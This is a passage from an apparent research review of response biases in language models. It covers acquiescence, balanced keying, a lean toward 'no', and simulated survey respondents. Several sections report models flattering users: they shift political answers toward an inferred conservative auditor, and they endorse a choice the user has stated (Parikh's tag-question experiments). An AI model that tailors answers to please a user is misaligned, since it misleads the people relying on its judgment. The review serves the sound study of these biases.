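Suppose that answers reflect only bias and noise. Two items keyed in the same direction then correlate positively, because the bias shifts both the same way. A forward-keyed item and a recoded reverse-keyed item correlate negatively, because recoding reverses the shift in the second item. A questionnaire with ten forward-keyed items has 45 pairs, all positively correlated, so it looks highly reliable. If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, 20 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the average correlation is slightly negative.

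### Negation, prompting and model size

Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and language models handle negation unreliably. Misread negations could have produced the result, because a respondent who overlooks reversals gives the same pattern of answers as one who tends to agree. Someone with a trait level of 4.2 who reads every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed averages 4.2 on both kinds of item. The formulas then give a trait level of 3.0 and a bias of +1.2. Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis with only the reverse-keyed items that contained no negation, and the correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

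A model might also misread a reversed item that contains no "not", treating "I keep my cool" as if it expressed anxiety. The direction of the apparent bias would then depend on the trait. A model that describes itself as kind and calm would seem to lean toward agreement on the agreeableness items and toward disagreement on the neuroticism items. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, which counts against this explanation.

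The link between reverse-keyed items and consistency also held under different prompts. The researchers varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they read its answer from the text or from the token probabilities, and the order of the response options. In all ten conditions, the correlation was between −.83 and −.95. They ran the proprietary models only in the standard condition. Dividing the models at 7.5 billion parameters made a difference of at most .09 in any condition.

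Larger open-weight models had slightly smaller biases on the personality questionnaire, but the relationship was weak (correlations between −.14 and −.25) and not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched an individual person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. More capable models are therefore less biased, and the study gives no reason to think the bias will stay at the same level in later models.

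### A bias in both directions

Some models had a positive b and others a negative one. If the models simply tended to agree, nearly all of them would have a positive b. "Acquiescence" therefore describes only some of the models, and the general finding is response bias.

Even a positive b has more than one possible cause. On these rating scales, agreeing more strongly also means choosing a different number and a different position in the list. A model that tends to choose high numbers would get the same estimate as one that tends to agree with statements. Balanced keying removes either bias from the trait score, but distinguishing between them requires changing the answer labels as well.

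Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy from training explains the pattern, since they would expect sycophancy to push models toward agreement. Social desirability does not explain the pattern either, because it produces consistent answers to opposite items, as in the example of the void clause. This analysis therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait, and balanced keying does not remove it.

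The study is limited to personality and risk, and it includes no base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes random variation from the answers, though they doubt that random sampling would change much. Ten proprietary models are too few for most statistical tests. The equation also has no term for a preference for the middle or ends of the scale, and estimating that preference would require more items.

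A more basic problem is that the items may not make sense for a language model. "I like to go to parties," for example, presupposes a body and a social life. Models might have stable dispositions that appear only in questions written for them, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that they have none. But the results do undermine treating a high alpha on a human questionnaire as proof that a model's score measures a trait.

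### The Political Compass Test

Some widely used instruments are unbalanced. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements, to place models on the left or right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified each statement by the political direction that agreement implies. They found 36 right-coded statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and 20 left-coded ones, such as "All authority should be questioned". The other six had no clear direction.

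Törnberg and Schimmel scored "agree" as 1 point and "strongly agree" as 2, with negative points for disagreement, and counted the points toward the right or the left depending on the statement. A respondent who answers "agree" to everything gets 36 points for the right and 20 for the left. Dividing the difference of 16 by the 62 statements gives a score of +0.26, slightly right of center. Answering "strongly agree" to everything gives +0.52.

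Nearly all of the imbalance is in the social statements, of which 25 are right-coded and 10 left-coded. The economic statements are almost balanced, with 11 right-coded and 10 left-coded. Someone who answers "agree" throughout therefore scores +0.43 on the social statements and +0.05 on the economic ones, and appears to be a social conservative with centrist economic views.

Törnberg and Schimmel gave the test to six models, whose average scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42, all on the left. They argue that the imbalance makes this result stronger, because a tendency to agree would have moved the scores to the right. That is correct for models that tend to agree, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models tend to disagree, which would move their scores to the left. A respondent who answers "strongly disagree" to every statement scores −0.52. A tendency to disagree would therefore be enough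 to produce Llama 4 Maverick's score of −0.42, but not the scores of the other five models, which were all −1.10 or lower.

Balancing the statements would not solve the other problem that Törnberg and Schimmel identified, which is that models can adapt their answers to the user. When they began the question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", five of the six models moved to the right of center. GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to +0.47. A model that adapts to a conservative user accepts more right-coded statements and rejects more left-coded ones. In the response model, this changes θ rather than b, so balancing does not cancel it.

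### Models as simulated survey respondents

Some researchers have models answer surveys in place of people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested how well this works using a 68-item workplace survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including their age, education and position, and told the models to answer as each person would.

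To measure agreement, the researchers averaged the forward and reverse means of the answers before any recoding. This is the estimate of b from the response model, on a different scale. On average, the models agreed more than the real employees did, by 0.24 of the employees' standard deviation. The differences ranged from −0.54 to +1.26 standard deviations. Twenty-nine of the 37 models were above the human level, and all six Claude models were below it. The bias went in both directions, as in the study by Meyer and colleagues, but here it leaned toward agreement overall.

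The researchers could calculate this index for only two of the survey's four scales, both about attitudes to change at work, because the scales for work engagement and job performance have no reverse-keyed items. If a model's bias carries over to the engagement scale, all of it goes into the score. A model such as Nova 2 Lite, which had the shift of +1.26, would then inflate its simulated employees' engagement scores, and the engagement data would not reveal the error.

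An earlier version of the audit reported a much larger average shift, +0.84. Its index subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean instead of averaging the two. By the formulas above, the bias cancels out of that difference, leaving twice the distance between the trait and the midpoint. The index therefore gave high "acquiescence" scores to respondents who answered consistently and had a favorable attitude.

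Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) describe the revised scoring in *Probable but Not Valid*. Besides using the faulty index, the original scoring compared recoded human answers with unrecoded model answers. DeepSeek 3.2's shift, the largest in the earlier version at +1.46, is +0.14 in the revised one. They now recommend checking the direction of reverse-keyed items in both data sets, and note that a single item with a known answer is enough to expose a mismatch.

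The later study covers 47 models that answer in text and reports forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. Compared with the employees, the median model agreed 1.20 standard deviations less with forward-keyed items and 1.40 more with reverse-keyed ones. Looking only at the reverse-keyed items would suggest that models acquiesce strongly, while the forward-keyed items would suggest the opposite. Both gaps arise mostly because the models answered the two kinds of item more similarly than people did. The median shift on the balanced index was only +0.21.

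The format of a model's answers may also affect how much it agrees. The later study included fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing text. Twelve of them agreed more than the employees did, one by 3.54 standard deviations. GPT-6 Luna is available in both forms, and its shift was +0.53 when it wrote text and +1.48 as a decision model. The researchers could not confirm that both versions use the same underlying model, and the prompts differed, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

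The simulated employees seem to contradict the findings of Meyer and colleagues in one respect. In every model tested in the first audit, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were negatively correlated, as they are in people. The results probably differ because Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, each with its own bias, while the audit compared 100 profiles within one model. Changing the profile changes the attitudes the model expresses but probably leaves its bias much the same. A constant bias does not affect a correlation, so a simulated sample can show the human pattern even when the model shifts every answer toward agreement.

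### What reverse-keyed items cost

Reverse-keyed items cause errors of their own, and some psychologists think these errors do more harm than acquiescence bias. One source of error is negation, as in the experiment with statements about numbers that Saris and colleagues cite. Another is inattention, since someone who has just agreed with several statements about feeling tired may not notice that the next one is about feeling fit.

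A fairly small share of inattentive respondents can change what a questionnaire seems to measure. Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers vary together, and they often interpret each group, or factor, as a separate trait. Schmitt and Stults, in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items* (1985), simulated respondents who ignored the reversed wording of some items. When only 10% of a sample did so, the reverse-keyed items formed their own factor. Psychologists call this a method factor because it comes from the wording and not from a trait.

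Real questionnaires show the same split. On a common measure of self-esteem, the positively and negatively worded items tend to form two factors, as if people had two kinds of self-esteem. In *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem* (1996), Herbert Marsh attributed the split mainly to the wording.

In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (2013), van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne analyzed 700 people's answers to a fatigue questionnaire with ten items worded in each direction. They found signs of inattention and confusion, and no evidence that the reversed items had prevented response bias. They recommended wording all the items in the same direction.

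Balanced keying can be useful even if it doesn't prevent biased or careless answers, because its purpose is to make a constant bias cancel in the total and to show how large that bias is. Wording all the items in one direction doesn't make people read more carefully, and it makes careless people harder to detect because someone who agrees with everything no longer contradicts themselves.

People's answers also became somewhat less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. Researchers have often taken such results to mean that reverse-keyed items are poorer measures, but Meyer and colleagues suggest that response bias may account for part of the effect, by making one-sided questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Comparing instruments cannot settle this, because they differ in content as well as keying.

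Careful wording can reduce the errors. Reversal and negation are separate features of an item, as the title of Weijters and Baumgartner's review *Misresponse to Reversed and Negated Items in Surveys* (2012) indicates. "I do not worry about things" reverses "I worry about things" by negating it, whereas "I keep my cool" reverses it without a "not". The second version is easier to read, but it is not an exact opposite, since a person can worry a lot and still keep their cool. Avoiding negation therefore makes an item more open to the objection that Christie raised about the reversed F-scale items.

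Meyer and colleagues propose an easier alternative, untested when they wrote, which keeps the statements as they are and reverses the response scale on half of them, so that 5 means "strongly agree" for some items and "strongly disagree" for others. This should cancel a preference for high numbers but not acquiescence, because a respondent who wants to agree can find "strongly agree" at either end of the scale.

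## Rewording experiments: do models agree with whatever is proposed?

Balanced keying compares answers to different statements, which may not be exact opposites. A rewording experiment keeps the content and changes only the form of the question, as survey researchers do in a split ballot. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so a researcher can ask the same model both forms. A model that tends to agree will call a clause valid more often when the question proposes it ("Is this clause valid?") than when the question offers a choice ("Valid or void?").

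### Survey questions recast as "Wouldn't you agree?"

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, reported the first explicit test of acquiescence in language models, according to Braun. They took 176 two-option questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and rewrote each to propose the first option. One original question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered "Yes" and "No". Both versions labelled their options A and B, and the proposed view was always A, so a constant preference for the first option would cancel out when the versions were compared.

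The nine models came from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, and each answered every version 50 times. Six chose a view significantly more often when the question proposed it, by 1.9 to 18.5 percentage points. One chose it 11.9 points less often, and two showed no clear change.

Tjuatja and colleagues also added typing errors and scrambled letters, which people generally read past, to test whether the models were reacting to the proposal or to any change in the prompt. Proposing a view to GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its choice of that view by 5.5 points, but one kind of scrambling lowered it by 28.7 points, so the 5.5-point rise means little. The three models with 70 billion parameters moved toward the proposed view by 7.3, 11.1 and 18.5 points, and none of the spelling changes affected them significantly. The researchers concluded that models do not generally reproduce human response biases. That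 is a fair summary of the five biases they tested, although the 70-billion-parameter models did behave somewhat like people on acquiescence.

Braun objects to the wording "Wouldn't you agree" because a "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous. The phrase also suggests that the asker already holds the view, so a model that agreed may have been sycophantic rather than acquiescent.

### Five phrasings of one legal question

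Braun's experiment used five newer models and nine sets of questions about legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. A typical English item gave the model a contract clause and asked about limits on liability. The neutral form offered a choice between "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other four proposed the first option and asked for a yes or no: "Does the clause specify a cap", "Do you agree that", "Don't you agree that" and "Do you disagree that".

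In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when asked about it in a plain yes/no question than in the neutral form. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option for 62.7% of the 3,394 items in the neutral form but said "yes" to it for only 36.8% in the plain yes/no form. Its rejection rate rose by 25.9 percentage points, and the other models' rates rose by between 15 and 41 points. "Do you agree" gave similar results, and "Don't you agree" gave a smaller shift in the same direction.

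Either a tendency to disagree or a preference for the word "no" would produce this result. The "disagree" form distinguishes between these explanations because answering "no" there means accepting the cap. Four of the five models still gave more "no" answers in this form than rejections in the neutral form, while Llama-3.3-70B gave 269 "no" answers against 1,626 rejections. Braun concluded that models are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

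The detailed results make this conclusion less secure. GPT-4o's shift comes entirely from the liability task. In the neutral form, it answered "Cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses, although only half of them had a cap. In the plain yes/no form, it found a cap in 214. Both counts are badly wrong, in opposite directions, and the difference between them is larger than GPT-4o's whole shift in English. On the other six tasks combined, GPT-4o moved toward "yes" by about 6 points and Llama-3.3-70B by about 5, while the remaining three models still moved toward "no".

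The answer key is a better baseline than a neutral form with its own bias. A model that got every English item right would answer "no" to the plain question 1,715 times. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B answered "no" more often than that, so by this standard they lean toward "no". Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B did so less often, so they lean toward "yes".

The "disagree" results are harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. A perfect model would say "no" 1,679 times. Braun's summary table lists fewer "no" answers than that for every model, which would mean all five lean toward "yes" on this wording. But the paper says its detailed results count a "no" to this question as a choice of the first option. The totals for that option match the answers that the summary table labels "yes". If the detailed results are labelled correctly, all five models said "no" more than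 1,679 times, which would strengthen Braun's conclusion and remove the exception. Braun published the models' replies, so someone could check which labels are correct, but until then the "disagree" results cannot show whether the models prefer the word "no".

In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern. In German, replacing the choice with the plain question more than tripled Mistral's rejections but reduced GPT-4o's by 24%. The language may not be the cause, because Braun had only one task in each language and the tasks had very different base rates. The proposed option was correct for 37 of the 755 German clauses (5%) and 2,333 of the 3,453 Polish ones (68%), compared with 49% of the English items.

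### "No" in place of "I don't know"

Other researchers had reported a lean toward "no" before Braun. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, turned reasoning problems into questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" The models were usually right when they said "yes", but they said "no" to many correct answers.

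Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word in the prompt. Some heads gave more weight to "No" than to "Yes" in the instructions, whatever the question was. About three quarters of the hundred heads that did this most strongly were the same across different kinds of reasoning problem, which suggests that the bias depends more on the answer words than on the subject.

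In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, three of the same researchers, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), then investigated when the bias appears. They first tested what each of four models knew by asking questions in a form that allowed the model to say it did not know, and sorted the questions by whether the model got them right, got them wrong or could not answer. They then asked each question again, both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two statements that meant the same as "yes" and "no".

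To measure the lean, they subtracted a model's accuracy on items whose correct answer was "yes" from its accuracy on items whose correct answer was "no". A model that says "no" too often does well on the "no" items and badly on the "yes" items, so its difference is positive. The averages for GPT-4o show how much the form mattered:

| GPT-4o | Yes/no question | Choice between statements |
|---|---|---|
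| Questions it had answered correctly | 0 points | −10 points |
| Questions it could not answer | +27 points | −16 points |

Song and colleagues score the effect of the form as half the gap between the two columns. For GPT-4o, the effect was about 5 points on questions it had answered correctly and 21 points on those it could not answer. On questions the model could not answer, the yes/no form produced the stronger lean toward "no" in 24 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven data sets. For Mistral-7B, however, the average lean toward "no" on these questions was slightly smaller in the yes/no form.

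The researchers call this a shortcut, in which a model without the relevant knowledge answers "no", much as a person might say "not that I know of". They tested this by allowing "Unanswerable" as a reply. On questions it could not answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to "Unanswerable" in 94% of the cases where it had answered "no", but in only 30–46% of those where it had answered "yes". However, the new option also led Qwen to abandon 60% of its previously correct "no" answers.

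A respondent who knows nothing about the subject has some reason to answer "no", because outside a benchmark most specific claims of the kind "this actor played that character" are false. But that reason applies equally to the choice between statements, where the models had no consistent lean. The lean on yes/no questions usually shrank for every model except Mistral after a small change, which was to list the answers as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" so that the model could reply with a letter.

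Asking the models to reason before answering usually made them lean more strongly toward "no". For example, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. When told to reason first, it named the author, wrote that there was no widely available information about his having studied there, and answered "no".

Reasoning had the opposite effect in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), which tested GPT-3.5 on arithmetic word problems. Changing the permitted answers from "True or False" to "Yes or No" lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 49.0%. When the model was told to solve the problem first, its accuracy was 80.3% and 80.0% in the two formats. The results may differ because the tasks do, since a model can work out an arithmetic answer instead of guessing but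 can't use reasoning to supply a fact it doesn't have.

### Yes/no answers compared with ratings

A researcher can also keep the statement fixed and replace the yes/no answer with a rating. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to answer as survey respondents with particular profiles. The models judged 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." On a 0–10 scale, with ratings above the middle counted as support, the models supported the statements 74.5% of the time. The figure fell to 60.7% when they had to answer "Yes" for support or "No" for opposition. People, by contrast, seem to agree more often in a yes/no format. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in that format than on a continuous scale.

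A preference for the word "no" cannot explain the whole drop. When the researchers replaced the words with digits, support was 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 did. Lu and colleagues infer a deeper inconsistency between the two formats. A simpler possibility is that the midpoint is the wrong place to divide the ratings. A respondent who rates a statement 6 out of 10 counts as a supporter, but might reasonably answer "no" if they reserve "yes" for firm support.

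Their second task gives clearer evidence about whether the models favor "yes" or "no", because it asked the question both ways. The models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. They answered "yes" to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time and "no" to "Is this headline negative?" 59.3% of the time. If a "no" to the second question counts as a positive judgment, the share of headlines judged positive more than doubled when the question was reversed.

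The models said "yes" to "positive" 23.2% of the time and to "negative" 40.7% of the time. These figures add up to 63.9%, whereas consistent answers would add up to 100%. Under the response model for balanced keying, if the bias is the same for both questions, it lowered each figure by about 18 points. The corrected share of positive headlines is then about 41%, close to the 39.9% that the models gave on the rating scale.

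However, Lu and colleagues also used a version with the neutral letters K and L, switching which letter meant "positive". There, the models called only 24.6% of the headlines positive. Against this baseline, answers to "Is this headline positive?" were almost unbiased, and nearly all of the distortion came from "Is this headline negative?" The same replies therefore show either an equal lean toward "no" on both questions or a large lean on one, depending on whether the ratings or the letters are closer to the models' real judgment.

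### Agreeing with a proposal and agreeing with a user

Of these questions, only "Wouldn't you agree" hinted at what the user thought. In October 2026, Parikh added such hints to the 20 everyday decisions described earlier. The 106 models saw neutral questions about each option, as well as statements with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh repeated the experiment with three versions of the neutral question. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers.

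| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with no alternative named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| "Is Luna the better choice?", after naming Luna and Willow | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

The neutral column is relevant to acquiescence. When the prompt gives both cats' names, they cannot both be the better choice, so a consistent model should say "yes" to no more than half of these questions. The average of 31% is well below that, but the models differ widely, even recent ones from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 5 said "yes" 79% of the time, so it must often have endorsed both options in the same pair, while Claude Opus 4.8 never said "yes". Some of the "no" answers were probably refusals to choose.

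The other two columns concern the user's influence. In the main version, which named no alternative, agreement was 27.3 points higher with the tentative tag than with the confident one, and 103 of the 106 models agreed more with the tentative tag. Part of this gap may arise because "maybe?" makes a weaker claim. A model can accept both that Luna might be the better choice and that Willow might be. This explanation applies less to Parikh's "Should I go with Luna?" version, where the gap was still 20.6 points.

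Newer models tend to agree less when the confident tag "right?" is added. Compared with the neutral question in the main version, the tag raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models showed a similar but unsteady reversal, and DeepSeek models showed none.

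Newer models still readily agree when the user states a preference without a tag such as "right?". GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" but rose by 48 when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" gave nearly the same results. The models seem to have learned to resist tag questions, so a sycophancy test that uses only tag questions would miss their agreement with preferences stated in other ways.

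The apparent direction of the tag's effect also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, the confident tag significantly reduced agreement in 81 models and increased it in none. With both options named, it reduced agreement in 14 and increased it in 12. The same models answered "yes" to the two neutral questions at very different rates. Within a model, a wording that raised neutral agreement by 10 points raised agreement under "right?" by only about 6, which shifted the tag's measured effect down by about 4. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement, for example, fell from 59% to 8% in the "Should I go with" version, but with both options named it started at 2% and had almost no room to fall.

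Asking about both options does not remove the effect of a habit of saying "yes" that grows stronger after a tag such as "right?". To test for this habit, Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, balancing which letter meant "yes". Of 49 models that had clearly resisted the tag, 48 still did so with letters. The apparent sycophancy of some other models largely disappeared, with the increase after "right?" shrinking from 32 points to 4 in MythoMax and from 16 to 0 in Qwen-2.5-72B. These models had been saying "yes" more often after a tag without becoming much more willing to endorse the user's choice.

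Acquiescence and sycophancy also vary separately across models. Within each version of the neutral question, a model's agreement rate was almost unrelated to the effect of the confident tag. A model that agrees readily when the user states no view is therefore not especially likely to yield to a user who asks for confirmation, so the two tendencies have to be tested separately.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to create part of the response to users. Parikh compared versions saved before and after this training in four openly available series of models. None of the earlier versions showed a clear difference between "maybe?" and "right?", but all four finished assistants did, by 10 to 28 points. The assistants also agreed more with a plainly stated preference. None resisted the confident tag, so these series do not show how the newer commercial models came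 to resist it.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

The neutral form, which is supposed to show what a model answers without bias, explains some of the disagreement. Braun's neutral form drew "Cap" for nearly every clause, and Parikh's three neutral questions gave three different baselines. Asking about both alternatives removes the need for a neutral form. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) did this with models that take images as well as text, asking whether the color or material of two objects was the same and, separately, whether it was different. The models gave the same answer to both versions 31.4% of the time. When the models first described each object without seeing the question and a fixed rule compared the descriptions, the figure fell to 3.4%. Much of the inconsistency therefore arose when the models turned what they saw into a yes or no.

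Designs that propose only one alternative have a related weakness. Parikh points it out in Braun's experiment, which asked whether a clause had a cap but never whether it was uncapped. A rise in "no" answers could reflect a preference for the word "no", a tendency to reject proposals, or a belief that fewer clauses are capped. Reversing the question rules out the last explanation. Huang and colleagues used opposing questions about their stories of people's conduct, and found that answers to plain questions leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, by 11 points on average. This is better evidence of a lean toward "no" than Braun's counts, but it does not show whether the models prefer the word or tend to reject what the question proposes. Huang and colleagues therefore varied the verdict, the answer word and its position separately.

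In Huang and colleagues' study, the size of the lean depended mostly on the combination of model and language, rather than on either alone. Negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" reversed the lean in 19 of the 48 combinations, at least when the researchers used a fixed rule to interpret the opening "yes" or "no". Some of these reversals may be errors caused by applying that rule to an ambiguous "yes".

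A single model can also lean toward "yes" or "no" depending on the subject matter and the instructions. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) asked 15 models whether medical texts contained errors. Qwen 3-8B reported an error in 36% of cases in a Chinese data set and 69% in a Japanese one. Seven of the 15 leaned toward "yes" with a neutral prompt and toward "no" with a more conservative one, on at least one data set. Bhatt and Ivanova's earlier experiment found that the direction varied with the model family and the kind of question. Their later study, which included example questions in the prompts, found a moderate lean toward "no" in all twelve models.

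Base rates cause a different kind of disagreement, because they affect how often even an unbiased model answers "no". A model that made no mistakes would answer "no" to 95% of Braun's German clauses and 32% of the Polish ones, so a difference in "no" counts between the two tasks mostly reflects the tasks themselves. Comparing two forms of the same question removes this effect only if the model finds both equally easy. If it guesses on one form but not the other, its "no" count will be closer to the base rate on the form where it doesn't guess.

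The models also differ from one another, including newer ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports strong, opposite preferences even in current reasoning models. The experiments therefore do not support a general rule that language models agree with whatever a question proposes. A lean toward "no" is more common on plain yes/no questions, but it has too many exceptions to assume it in an untested model. Agreement with a preference the user has plainly stated is much more consistent, and it rose in nearly all of Parikh's models.

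## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

### Moral advice that changes with the question

Language models can give opposite moral advice about the same act, depending on whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that favors it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found this in most of the models it tested. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it.

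The first of the four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good to 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). On the dilemmas, the models favored doing nothing more often than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias. The models also showed this bias when the question was whether to help others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required leaving things as they were.

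In the second study, which had 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and found that most models also tended to answer "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception. The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" The average gap between the "yes" and "no" forms of a question was 4.6 percentage points among the study's 491 participants and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

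The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training therefore seems to produce the biases, at least in this family of models.

A preference for "no" is easy to mistake for a preference for inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 pairs of scenarios. One pair involves a badly injured deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to intervene. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer lives in the first and dies in the second. The share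 of pairs in which a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B).

The OMIT benchmark counts these pairs as omission bias, but a model biased toward the word "no" would give the same answers. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help separate the two explanations, because the model would have to answer "yes" to do nothing. Cheung and colleagues included rewordings of this kind, so they could report a lean toward "no" in addition to omission bias.

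### Why reversing the question is not enough

Cheung and colleagues' rewordings show that the form of a question affects the answer, but not which feature of the form is responsible. Huang investigated this using 20 dilemmas from their materials, including one about paying a ransom. The simplest test is a flip pair, two forms of a question that differ in a single factor. For the ransom dilemma, the forms are "Do you approve paying the ransom?" and "Do you oppose paying the ransom?", each followed by an instruction to answer only with yes or no.

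If a model answers "no" to both forms of a flip pair, it may favor the word "no", favor the option printed second, or tend to reject whatever a question proposes. The pair cannot distinguish these explanations because all three predict "no" to both forms.

Huang varied the answer word, its position and the verdict separately. The experiment used about 1.35 million prompts, each in a new conversation, to test ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care, so the main analyses use at most 18 of the 20 dilemmas. The dilemmas may also have been in the models' training data. Huang argues that this matters less when comparing two wordings given to the same model, since any familiarity affects both.

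### Separating the word from its position

Let a be the share of "yes" answers to the "approve" question and o the share of "yes" answers to the "oppose" question. The inconsistency between them is then:

d = a + o − 1

A consistent model that approves of an act in 30% of its replies opposes it in the other 70%, so d is 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0. The value of d is −1 for a model that always says "no" and +1 for one that always says "yes".

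To separate word from position, Huang asked both questions with "yes" first in the instruction and again with "no" first. Let w be the pull toward the word "yes" and q the pull toward the first option, with negative values for pulls toward "no" and toward the second option. When "yes" comes first, a preference for the first option adds to the "yes" answers. When "no" comes first, the same preference reduces them:

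d (yes first) = w + q

d (no first) = w − q

As in balanced keying, adding and subtracting separates the two: half the sum of the contrasts is w, and half the difference is q.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast in the experiment. With "yes" first, d was −0.91, so the model answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, counting both forms equally. Huang splits this into a word term of −0.70 and a position term of −0.21. By the second equation, d was about −0.48 with "no" first, so the model answered "yes" to about 26% of the questions. Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored "no" in either order, and more so when "no" came second.

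The exact split is less certain than the direction because many of Sonnet 4.5's replies contained no usable "yes" or "no", especially when "no" came first in the instruction. Huang could use only 43% of the planned sets of matched replies.

### Separating the word from the verdict

The word term still combines two possible causes, a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for affirming what the question proposes, because "yes" always does the latter. Huang separated them by telling the model to reply with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each question had eight versions, covering every combination of approve or oppose, A or B for yes, and which letter came first.

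Across the eight versions, each letter means "yes" half the time and comes first half the time. Affirming favors the act in half of the versions and opposes it in the other half. Averaging the versions therefore cancels out any preference for a letter, a position or an act. If a model still affirms more than half of the questions, it has verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict. This is closer to what survey researchers mean by acquiescence than a word or position effect is.

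The table gives the results for five models without reasoning. Verdict attachment is on the same scale as d, so a value of zero means a model affirmed half the questions.

| Model | Contrast with "yes" first | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
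| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment is close to zero, so its "no" answers seem to come from a preference for the word itself rather than a tendency to reject proposals. This estimate covers only 11 dilemmas, again because of unusable replies. Tests with other labels also suggest a preference for negative wording. When "I do" and "I do not" replaced the letters, with each one meaning "yes" half the time, Sonnet 4.5 favored "I do not" by 0.60, though on only nine dilemmas. Its preference between the digits 1 and 2 was much weaker, at 0.23.

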